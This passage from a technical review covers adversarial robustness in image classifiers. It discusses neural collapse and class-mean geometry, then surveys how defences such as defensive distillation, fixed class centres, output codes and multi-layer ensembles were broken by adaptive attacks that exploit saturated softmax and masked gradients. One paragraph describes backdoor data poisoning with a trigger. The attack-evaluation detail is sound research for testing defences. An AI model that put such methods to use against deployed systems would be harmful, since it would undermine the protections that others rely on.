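- The class vectors line up with the centred means: w_k/‖w_k‖ − m_k/‖m_k‖ → 0.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean μ_k is nearest to g(x).

With ten classes the cosine is −1/9, so any two centred means are 96.4° apart. With 100 classes the angle is 90.6°.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two parts imply the other two if the final layer is the best one for those features under either a squared-error or a largest-margin criterion. Once the class vectors are proportional to the centred means, the logit of class k is proportional to m_k · (g(x) − μ), apart from a constant that all classes share. The centred means are equally long, so the largest logit belongs to the class with the nearest mean, which is the fourth part. The centroids of Hess and colleagues have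 the same property but may lie far from any image's features. After collapse, the real class means can take their place.

Not all trained networks collapse fully. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance ranges from about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST to more than 1 on a reduced ImageNet, and that common regularisers hinder full collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 trained for the standard number of steps on photographs of birds or faces. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse on training images does not carry over to test images, and that more collapse in training can go with worse test performance.

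### The early case for robustness

Papyan and colleagues expected the simplex to make networks harder to attack. Their argument comes from linear algebra: a matrix that stretches some directions much more than others can amplify small noise when someone solves equations with it, whereas the matrix of simplex means stretches all the relevant directions equally. They also considered Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to features that lie at class means of length at most 1. As σ shrinks, the simplex makes errors rarest, with a probability that falls roughly as

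exp( −K / (4(K − 1)σ²) )

The constant K/(4(K − 1)) is half the squared feature margin of a simplex, so this is the same optimum Pang and colleagues found by maximising distances.

Han and colleagues make a similar argument for networks trained with a squared-error loss. They measure the gap between classes relative to the within-class spread, in the direction where this relative gap is smallest. In their model of training, this relative gap grows without limit, which they say makes the classes easier to separate under both random and adversarial noise.

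Both arguments assume noise in the features, whereas an attacker changes pixels. In Han and colleagues' model, training can set the features freely, so the model has no extractor to turn a change in pixels into a change in features.

Both papers also attacked 100 test images per network with DeepFool, which follows gradients to find a small l2 change that alters the prediction. They then divided the length of the change by the length of the image. The table gives the gain in this ratio between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch.

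| Loss | Networks | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 21 | 0.025 | 0.245 |
| squared error | 15 | 0.176 | 0.928 |

The means are much larger than the medians, so a few networks account for most of the improvement. Some of these gains look implausibly large. If they are plain differences, as the wording suggests, a median of 0.176 and a mean of 0.928 imply that the seven best networks in the second row gained about 1.8 on average. Replacing an image with an unrelated one of the same length takes a change of only about 1.41 image lengths. DeepFool had probably failed to find the smallest change for many of those images, as expected when gradients are masked. The median gains are more believable, but they compare two points in training, and much else changed between them, including the learning rate and the size of the logits.

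### Leaps from one class mean to another

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the arrangement directly in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18, both convolutional, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the same images. On CIFAR images this noise has an l2 length of about 1.74, which is also the maximum l2 length of the attack's perturbation.

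The collapse measurements for images with noise nearly matched those for clean images. The attack reduced accuracy to zero. When the attacked images were grouped by their true classes, they no longer clustered, and their means no longer formed a simplex.

Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the class that the network predicted for them. The groups' averages varied in length but pointed in nearly the same directions as the clean means of the predicted classes. The paper plots the angles and gives 0.2 radians, or 11.4°, as a reference value to compare with the 96.4° between two classes. It calls this shift toward the predicted class cluster leaping. An attack that only lowers the probability of the correct class could in principle have moved the features somewhere that belongs to no particular class.

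These averages are weaker evidence than they appear that attacked images leap into the new class. If every attacked image stopped exactly on a boundary, halfway between its own class mean and another, and each class received equal numbers from all the others, the contributions of the source classes would largely cancel, because the centred means of a simplex add up to zero. With ten classes, the average of the images entering a class would then point exactly along that class's mean, at 4/9 of its length, even though no image had moved past the boundary.

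A second experiment largely removes this doubt. Su and colleagues used targeted attacks to move every image of class 1 towards class 2, every image of class 2 towards class 3, and so on in a circle. All the attacks succeeded, and each group of attacked images came from a single original class. The group averages lined up with the new classes' vectors, whereas they would have been about 48° from the new classes' means if the images had stopped on the boundary. The angles between the averages also approached those of a simplex. However, the averages remained uneven in length, and the attacked images scattered around them more widely than clean images do. The attacks therefore did not reproduce the new class's feature vectors exactly, but this isn't necessary to make the network confident in that class.

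These measurements are strong evidence that spacing the classes evenly is not a sufficient defence. The class means were about as far apart as their lengths allow, and the features of the training images were very close to those means, so the feature margins were close to the largest possible. Pixel noise of length 1.74 barely moved the features, but attacks of at most that length moved them across a class boundary and aligned them with another class, because the feature extractor responds far more strongly to some directions of change than to others.

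Attacks disturbed the arrangement steadily more as their strength increased from 2/255 to 8/255. The findings were similar for l2 attacks and for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images.

### Robust networks with and without collapse

When Su and colleagues used adversarial training instead, collapse held even under attack. They trained until the networks classified every training image correctly both before and after the attack. The class means of the clean images formed a simplex, and so did those of the attacked images, which were spread somewhat more around their means. The angle between the two sets of means first grew, as the network became accurate enough for attacks to disrupt its predictions, and then fell towards zero. By the end of training the two simplexes coincided, so choosing the nearest class mean classified the attacked training images correctly.

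It would be natural to conclude that a network needs this shared simplex to be robust, but TRADES is a counterexample. This variant of adversarial training balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy with the loss

L(x, y) + β · KL( p(x), p(x̄) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities differ between the clean image x and an attacked version x̄, which is computed with PGD to maximize that difference. Su and colleagues set β to 6 and drove both terms close to zero. Relative to the spread between classes, the spread within classes was still about ten times as large as after adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex.

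| Training | Clean training images | Attacked training images |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | simplex | near the directions of the wrong classes' means |
| adversarial | simplex | same simplex, correct classes, more spread |
| TRADES | no simplex | no simplex |

Collapse therefore does not make ordinary networks robust, and TRADES networks are robust without it. Adversarial training produced a shared simplex on the training set, but on test images the features of attacked images no longer formed one, and robust accuracy was below 40%. Much of the arrangement on the training set reflects how closely the network fitted those images and the attacks on them.

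### Nearest-mean classifiers on early layers

Su and colleagues also followed the images through the layers. In an ordinary network, clean images of the same class gradually draw together. Attacked images cluster about as well as clean ones in the early layers, and the two separate only in later layers.

To test whether the early layers still held usable information about the correct class, Su and colleagues computed the class means at each layer and assigned every attacked image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, this method classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly, on both training and test images. The full network classified none of the attacked training images correctly. The early-layer accuracy was higher than in adversarially trained networks, but Su and colleagues warn against comparing the two because each network faced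 attacks made for it.

The 40% does not mean that an early-layer classifier is robust, because the attack did not target the nearest-mean rule. PGD built these images to fool the whole network, by following gradients through every layer up to the final logits. An adaptive attack would follow the gradient of the distances to the early-layer means, but Su and colleagues did not run one. Using fewer layers does not in itself make a classifier robust, since the linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues trained on raw pixels was fragile.

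The result is more useful for showing where in the network the attack takes effect. The attack had little effect on the early layers of these networks, and the features left their class mostly in the later layers of the extractor. This is consistent with the layer-by-layer bounds for AlexNet, in which moderate stretching at each layer multiplies into a very large total. It gives no reason to single out the final linear layer, because the features have already left their class by the time they reach it.

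### How regularisers move the features

Label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix pull features towards the origin, where the cone-shaped class regions meet. Park and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-50 and measured the same shift in Swin-T, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The cosine in the table is between an image's features and the point where its class has the lowest loss. The attack is the one-step gradient attack at 8/255.

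| Training of Swin-T | Feature size | Cosine | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary labels | 1.38 | 0.36 | 83.9% |
| label smoothing | 0.67 | 0.44 | 79.0% |
| Mixup | 0.66 | 0.46 | 71.9% |
| CutMix | 0.72 | 0.51 | 77.1% |

Park and colleagues used published weights for three other networks. The more strongly regularised versions again had smaller features, and their attack success rates were 3.0 to 12.5 percentage points lower, but the versions may also differ in other details of their training.

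Every boundary is closer near the point of a cone, so moving features towards it ought to make them easier to attack. Park and colleagues checked this by applying the same attack budget of 8/255 to each network and measuring how far the features moved. Features also moved less in networks where they were smaller. The team concluded that the direction in which a feature moves matters more than its distance from the origin.

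This finding also means that shrinkage alone probably explains little. If the features and their movements shrink by the same factor, the angles don't change, and because the biases in these networks are close to zero, the predictions under attack stay almost the same. Any real gain must come from a change in the angles, but the cosines are only a rough guide to how well a network resists attack. CutMix gave Swin-T the best-aligned features, yet the attack succeeded more often against the CutMix model than against the Mixup model. All these figures come from a single gradient step. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary CIFAR networks got every prediction wrong after ten steps at the same budget, so part of the gain might disappear under a stronger attack.

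### Cause or by-product

None of these measurements can settle whether collapse affects robustness, because training changes the class means, the class vectors and the extractor together. Papers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same facts. *FG-UAP* (2022) argues that collapse helps the attacker because, when all the images of a class have nearly the same features, one change to the pixels can fool most of them. This argument is incomplete, because two images with the same features may still respond differently to the same pixel change. Their responses depend on the extractor's gradient at each image, which collapse does not constrain.

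Where an image lands also doesn't show why it landed there. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training set so that the network links a chosen pattern, called the trigger, to one target class. The means of clean CIFAR-10 classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's mean. With the trigger added, images from the same classes had means 1.1 to 1.8 units away and clustered more tightly than clean images. These images moved because the network had learned the trigger as a shortcut from its training data, although the result looks much like a leap between class means.

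Perfect collapse does not by itself make a classifier robust. Given any classifier that is vulnerable to adversarial examples, one can build an extractor that outputs the simplex point of whichever class that classifier predicts. The class means are then evenly spaced, and every image the original classifier gets right has features exactly at its class mean, so the nearest-mean rule also classifies it correctly. Every adversarial example for the original classifier still works, because the extractor's output switches to a different simplex point exactly where the original prediction changes.

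Some researchers still try to gain robustness by rearranging the classes. *3D-ANC* (2025) aims for evenly spaced class centres to protect networks that recognise objects from sets of 3D points. *CCAR* (2026) argues that the simplex is the wrong target because it spreads information across all the feature dimensions. It proposes a block-diagonal arrangement, with nearly empty regions meant to absorb an attack. If each class has its own block of features, the class means are perpendicular, which gives a slightly smaller feature margin than a simplex of the same size. Any benefit would have to come from a less sensitive feature extractor.

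Deliberately changing the amount of collapse is a better test than watching it develop. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) added a penalty to the training loss that limits the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. Combined with a rule for choosing which images to label and another for adjusting the penalty's strength, it reached 73.4% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 1.7 percentage points more than the labelling rule alone. In the paper's robustness tests, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was close to zero. The penalty controls only how compact the classes are, not the angles between them, and the training did not include attacked images. Compact classes may still help a network whose extractor is already robust.

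## Tests of redesigned classifiers trained on ordinary images

Alqithami's penalty made the classes compact, but accuracy under AutoAttack was still close to zero. Other researchers have reported large gains without training on adversarial images, by changing the softmax, the class centres, how the classes are encoded or the decision rule. Most of those gains vanished when others repeated the tests with better attacks. The original attacks had often failed only because they had no gradient to follow in the new design.

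### Defensive distillation and the saturated softmax

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early defence of this kind. It adds a temperature T to the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, also at the high temperature, and uses it to classify new images at T = 1.

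Papernot and colleagues tested this with an attack that changes a small number of pixels to make the network predict a class the attacker has chosen. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients used in the attack also shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which the team took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to small changes.

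Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a less favorable explanation. A network trained at temperature T = 100 must produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities, and the logits stay large when T returns to 1. On MNIST, the logits' absolute values summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

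Large logits matter to an attacker because of the form of the cross-entropy gradient, which Croce and Hein write out:

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇ₓz_j

Every term contains either the probability of a wrong class or the amount by which the correct class's probability falls short of 1. The table shows these factors for an image of a cat as the logits grow.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probability of dog | 1 − probability of cat |
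|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.245 | 0.335 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 200, 100, 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The gradients of the logits grow only tenfold from row to row, far too little to compensate. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart near 1, so the computer stores the cat's probability in the last row as exactly 1. Numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ lose precision in this format, and many processors replace them with zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero. Attacks that use only the gradient's signs work with a gradient of any size except zero, which has no sign.

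Multiplying all the class vectors and biases by 100 multiplies both the logit gap and ‖w_i − w_j‖ by 100, so the class boundary and the feature margin stay the same.

Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network by dividing its logits by the temperature T before the softmax and making two other small changes to an existing attack. They got the network to classify 96.4% of MNIST digits as the class they had chosen. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for the distilled one.

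*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) varied the distillation temperature T. The original attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. The paper's own l2 attack always succeeded, and the size of the change it needed was almost uncorrelated with the temperature (correlation −0.05). The paper also tested an attack that didn't use the distilled network's gradients. Changes that made an ordinary network choose the wrong class by a wide margin nearly always fooled the distilled network too, though the margin had to be about twice as wide as the one needed to fool a second ordinary network.

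Two results fit this explanation less well. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Distillation also raised the average l2 length of a successful change towards a random class, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They describe this as almost no added value, but the CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, and the temperature experiment that provides evidence against a real effect used only MNIST. Even if the gain is real, it is much smaller than the original success rates suggested.

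Saturation can also occur in networks whose designers never meant to change the softmax. One network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained for robustness classified 81.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 79.7% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero. When Croce and Hein divided its logits by a constant, plain PGD became much more effective. AutoAttack's logit-difference loss avoids the problem:

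−(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is −0.5 for both the logits 2, 1 and 0 and the logits 200, 100 and 0. An attack using a version of this loss cut the network's accuracy to 41.2%.

### Fixed class centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the softmax from training. They argued that cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so it allows features to spread far apart instead of gathering them in dense clusters. They expected dense clusters to improve robustness because robust training seems to need more examples than ordinary training, and a dense region supplies many examples close together.

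Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss starts from the simplex that Pang, Du and Zhu had proved optimal a year earlier. Before training, it fixes a centre μ_k of length C for each class at one of the simplex's points. Training then minimises

L(x, y) = ½ ‖g(x) − μ_y‖²

and the network predicts the class with the nearest centre. With C = 10 and ten classes, the centres are 14.9 apart, and features that sit exactly on their centre have a margin of 7.45. The loss never mentions the other classes, because the fixed centres already keep them apart.

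The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong classification, while a targeted one must produce a particular class. The last column is the average l2 length of the smallest change that the Carlini–Wagner attack found.

| Training | Unaltered | Untargeted | Targeted | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | at most 1% | 0.07 |
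| simplex centres with a softmax | 92.4% | 9.7% | at most 1% | 0.10 |
| squared distance, random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% | not given |
| squared distance, simplex centres | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 0.17 |

Taken at face value, the table is good evidence that changing the classifier's geometry makes it more robust to adversarial examples. Dropping the softmax and spacing the centres evenly both help, without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

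Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200. The design implies roughly these values if the logits are negative squared distances, since 14.9² is 222. A softmax gives a class with a logit of −200 a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a 32-bit number can't represent. As with distillation, they divided the logits by a constant, but accuracy under attack fell only from 24% to 18%. When they dropped the softmax and moved the features directly towards the other classes' centres, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

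Croce and Hein got the same result with a ready-made set of attacks. The network classified 93.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.5% under their cross-entropy attack. Accuracy fell to 35.8% under Square Attack, and to zero under both the attack based on logit differences and the one that looks for the nearest boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper contained no analysis of adaptive attacks, which isn't quite fair. Pang and colleagues did replace the cross-entropy in their attacks with their own loss, and the table's figures for squared distances come from those attacks. But their untargeted version pushed the features away from the correct centre, which can raise the loss a great deal without changing the prediction. For example, features that move from length 10 to length 20 along their own centre's direction are then 10 units from that centre, further than the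 margin of 7.45, but every other centre is more than 23 units away.

Their targeted version pulled the features towards one wrong centre. The later attack did this for every wrong class and counted as successful on an image if any attempt worked. If nine separate attempts each failed on 26.6% of images, and the failures were independent, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows how much testing a single target can overstate a defence's robustness.

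Pang and colleagues also offered a gradient-free attack as evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy under that attack fell from 57% to 41% and then 37% as they gave it more computation, approaching the accuracy under the gradient attack. They took this as a sign that the robustness was genuine, but a safer conclusion would have been that the attack was still improving when they stopped.

The features clustered around well-spaced centres, but the attacks still moved them far enough to change the prediction. If an image's features start on their centre, they must move at least 7.45 units to change the prediction. The designers reported that an image change of length 0.17 was enough on average, so the extractor stretched that change by a factor of roughly 44.

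### Prototypes, centroids and blocks of features

Other designs let the network learn its class centres. Mustafa and colleagues (2019) pull features towards a learned prototype of their class and push the prototypes of different classes apart. They reported 32.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Croce and Hein measured 0.28%. Even the cross-entropy attack cut this network's accuracy to 8.2%, so masking explains only part of the difference. Taghanaki and colleagues built a network that passes its features through a learned distance function before classifying them. Its robust accuracy on MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3 fell from a reported 64.3% to zero.

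Hess and colleagues tested their centroid-based Gauss network on one-pixel attacks, which can change a single pixel by any amount. This test provides little evidence about robustness to small changes spread over the image. In a linear CIFAR-10 classifier whose weights are all the same size, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 has about 32 times the effect of changing the three values of one pixel from 0 to 1.

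Some researchers keep the distances but replace the exponential in the softmax with a polynomial expression, such as one that makes each probability proportional to 1/distance². Suppose an image's features are 1 unit from the centre of their own class and 14.9 units from the centres of nine others. A softmax of the negative squared distances gives each of the other classes a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶, whereas the inverse square gives each about 0.004. The gradient does not vanish under the inverse square, so robustness is easier to test accurately. Both rules choose the class with the nearest centre, so any real gain in robustness would have to come from the features that the network learns under the new rule.

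*Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) assigns each class its own block of features. With 512 features and 100 classes, each block has five features and the remaining 12 are unassigned. The penalty added to the cross-entropy is the average of h_j² over all features outside the correct class's block, where h_j is the value of feature j.

They derive what they call certified robustness. When the blocks are perfectly separate, no change δ shorter than

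min_{k≠y} (w_y · h) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

can alter the prediction. This is the feature margin again, and δ is a change to the features. The proof puts no limit on how far a change in pixels can move them, so it certifies nothing about images.

The experiments support that reading. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method beat ordinary training under random noise and one-step attacks, but did only about as well under 20 steps of PGD. Samanta and colleagues conclude that their geometry does not resist repeated optimisation. They did not test an attack designed for the penalty, though such an attack could only have lowered the method's score.

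The blocks did help with a different problem, noisy labels. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were noisy, a linear classifier on the features was 74.2% accurate with the penalty and 52.7% without it.

### Output codes

With an error-correcting output code, a separate classifier predicts each bit of the codeword, and the network chooses the class with the nearest codeword. Four classes could have the codewords 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011. Any two of these differ in at least three places, so the network still chooses the right class if one bit is wrong. For example, 11110 is one bit away from 11100 and at least two from the others. If each bit were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would be wrong only 2.3% of the time.

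An attacker can try to cause several bit errors at once. Changing 11100 to 11010, for example, takes two bit flips and changes the prediction to the fourth class. The code helps only if one small change to the image can't easily flip several bits, and that depends on the networks that predict the bits.

Verma and Swami reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues saw the second figure as a clear sign of gradient masking. It is too high to be the true robust accuracy, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can get more than 10% right on identical images from ten equally common classes.

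The cause was the code that combined the outputs. It squeezed each output to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm, losing precision. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the unneeded steps and used differences between logits, accuracy fell below 20%. Targeting each wrong class from several starting points brought it below 5%.

Work on output codes has continued with *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025), which learns the codewords from the data. It first trains the network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same image, with added penalties that make the bits differ from one another and keep the classes' codewords far apart. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for two of the method's three versions and for two networks without codes.

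| Network | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| same pretraining, no code | 90.1% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| code updated during training | 90.3% | 40.8% | 3.2% |
| code fixed, network retrained | 84.3% | 21.9% | 14.5% |

Chou and Chen did not design an attack for their method, and they do not state the perturbation budget, so the 14.5% is hard to interpret. It may hold up better than Verma and Swami's 57% did, because saturation is unlikely to be the problem. Chou and Chen's probabilities come from a softmax of cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so with ten classes no probability can exceed about 0.45. The second row also shows that pretraining accounts for some of the gain against one-step attacks.

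Similar reasoning motivates diverse ensembles, which are groups of networks meant to make different errors. Pang's group trained one with a penalty on similar predictions and reported 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of only 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues found nothing in the design that should mask gradients. The original attack had used only ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack a few times and adding a second kind of attack reduced accuracy to zero.

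### Classifiers on several layers

Su and colleagues found that the early layers of an attacked network still hold some evidence of the correct class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made the same observation and built a defence on it. They train a linear classifier on each of several layers and combine the results, so that an attacker has to fool many layers at once. The network also receives each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and small random shifts.

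Averaging the layers' logits would let a single badly fooled layer override the rest. To prevent this, the paper's rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any layer now gives that class. Finally, it takes the median score for each class across the layers, or the third highest in the released code. In the following example, an attack has fooled only the third layer.

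| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 7.3 | 0 |
| CrossMax (median) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

CrossMax can choose a different class than averaging the predictions would, such as cat instead of dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Attacks on the network also tended to add recognisable features of the new class to the image, as earlier work had found with genuinely robust networks.

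The first version of the re-test reported some changes as within the limit when they were far outside it. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image.

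In the corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program. They trained the defence with its released code, and the resulting networks scored slightly lower than the larger, unreleased ones. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images as the attack improved.

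| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| attack built against plain averaging | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| best combination | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that CrossMax had been hiding the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, found image changes that fooled this simpler network, and applied them to the full defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, those changes should have fooled it less often than a direct attack, but they fooled it much more often. CrossMax takes medians and maxima, which pass on the gradient of only a few scores, and the selection of scores shifts as the image changes.

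An earlier check had already suggested that the original attack could miss adversarial examples. The team used a general test that alters a network so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the original attack on it. The attack found them only 60% of the time.

Fort maintains that the defence keeps some real robustness when attacks respect the limit. The corrected figures are consistent with this, since 10.9% is above the zero that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually score, though a sample of 100 images leaves an uncertainty of several points. He adds that bounded attacks often produce changes that make sense to people, which Zhang and colleagues saw in only some of their images. Because the defence combines a new decision rule with noise and lower resolutions, even a precise figure would not show how much the rule contributes.

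### Generative classifiers and matched features

A generative classifier scores each class by how well it could have produced the image. A 2019 design uses an encoder to generate hidden variables for each class, and decoders to reconstruct the image and the label from them. The classifier picks the class whose variables do this best, and a detector rejects images whose probabilities look unusual. Ordinary attacks did badly against this design, even with very large budgets.

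Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms in each class's score made much difference. Attacking that term alone with PGD reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the detector caught few of the attacked images.

The CIFAR-10 version had a simpler weakness. Its generative model works on features from a layer of an ordinary VGG network rather than on pixels. Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched for a change within 8/255 that brought an image's features close to those of an unaltered image from another class. The altered images fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

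This result matters for what a better classifier can do with ordinary features. Ilyas and colleagues had achieved something similar with their control images, but using changes of unlimited size, while the changes here stayed within the standard limit. The features may not have matched exactly, and the test covered only one layer of one network, but the match was close enough to deceive two quite different decision rules that used the same features. Tramèr and colleagues note that such matches are hard to achieve against adversarially trained networks, which again suggests that the vulnerability lies in the feature extractor.

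Another generative design, JEM, did better. Grathwohl and colleagues train a standard classifier network so that its logits also indicate how plausible the image is. Before classifying an image, they can adjust it in a few steps to make it more plausible. Croce and Hein re-tested JEM on CIFAR-10 with and without these steps.

| Steps | Budget | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.6% |
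| 10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 48.0% |
| 0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.9% |

Most of the benefit of the ten steps disappeared. The version with no steps kept 42.6% accuracy at half the usual budget, without training on attacked images. Stevinson and colleagues' ordinary transformers kept less than 14% at a quarter of the usual budget. These results show that networks can be more robust than ordinary cross-entropy training makes them. They aren't evidence for a better final layer, because JEM's training objective affects every layer.

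### How much the failures prove

The next table lists the main re-tests. It shows robust accuracy, except for distillation, where it shows the share of images on which the attack failed. The score for "Ensemble everything everywhere" comes from the released code.

| Design | Images and budget | Before | After | Attack made for the design | Re-test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| defensive distillation | MNIST, few pixels | 99.6% | 3.6% | yes | Carlini and Wagner |
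| fixed centres | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% | yes | Tramèr and colleagues |
| output codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | yes | Tramèr and colleagues |
| diverse networks | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | no, longer standard attacks | Tramèr and colleagues |
| learned prototypes | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.3% | 0.3% | no | Croce and Hein |
| learned distance function | MNIST, 0.3 | 64.3% | 0% | no | Croce and Hein |
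| JEM, ten steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.9% | no | Croce and Hein |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 61.8% | 10.9% | yes | Zhang and colleagues |

Poor testing explains the high scores, but not why the networks were fragile. The designs with class centres are the most informative about that fragility because their geometry worked as intended. Small changes in the image still moved the features away from well-spaced centres, as in Su and colleagues' collapsed networks. These losses constrain only where the features of unaltered training images should lie, so they don't limit how far the extractor can move the features of a slightly altered image.

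The geometry may still make a difference, but a test at the standard budget of 8/255 can't show it when both networks score about zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.07 against the cross-entropy network of Pang and colleagues, 0.17 against their network with fixed centres, and 0.63 or more against the networks they trained on attacked images. Stronger attacks might reduce the 0.17, but if that figure holds, fixed centres more than doubled the input margin.

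## Tests of redesigned classifiers combined with adversarial training

Testing a redesigned classifier at the standard perturbation budget can be more informative when the network is also adversarially trained. Adversarial training makes the feature extractor less sensitive to small changes in the image, so a wider feature margin might measurably improve robust accuracy.

Moving ten class means from perpendicular directions to a simplex widens the feature margin by 5.4%. If the extractor stays the same, a network should then resist perturbations of about 8.4/255 as well as it resisted 8/255 before. Mądry and colleagues' network lost 41.5 points of accuracy between no attack and 8/255, or about 5 points per 1/255, so by a rough estimate the simplex would add 2 points of accuracy at 8/255. The real gain is probably smaller, since Su and colleagues found that adversarial training already produces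 a simplex on the training images. But the classifier could also help indirectly, because the attacks used in training follow gradients that pass through it.

### Turning logits into cosines

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, combined adversarial training with a kind of classifier common in face recognition. Without a bias, a logit is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

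w_k · g(x) = ‖w_k‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θ_k

Here θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the class vector of class k. Hypersphere embedding makes three changes:

1. It divides the feature vector by its length.
2. It drops the biases and divides each class vector by its length, so that the logit of class k is simply cos θ_k.
3. During training only, it subtracts a margin m from the correct class's cosine and multiplies every cosine by a scale s before the softmax.

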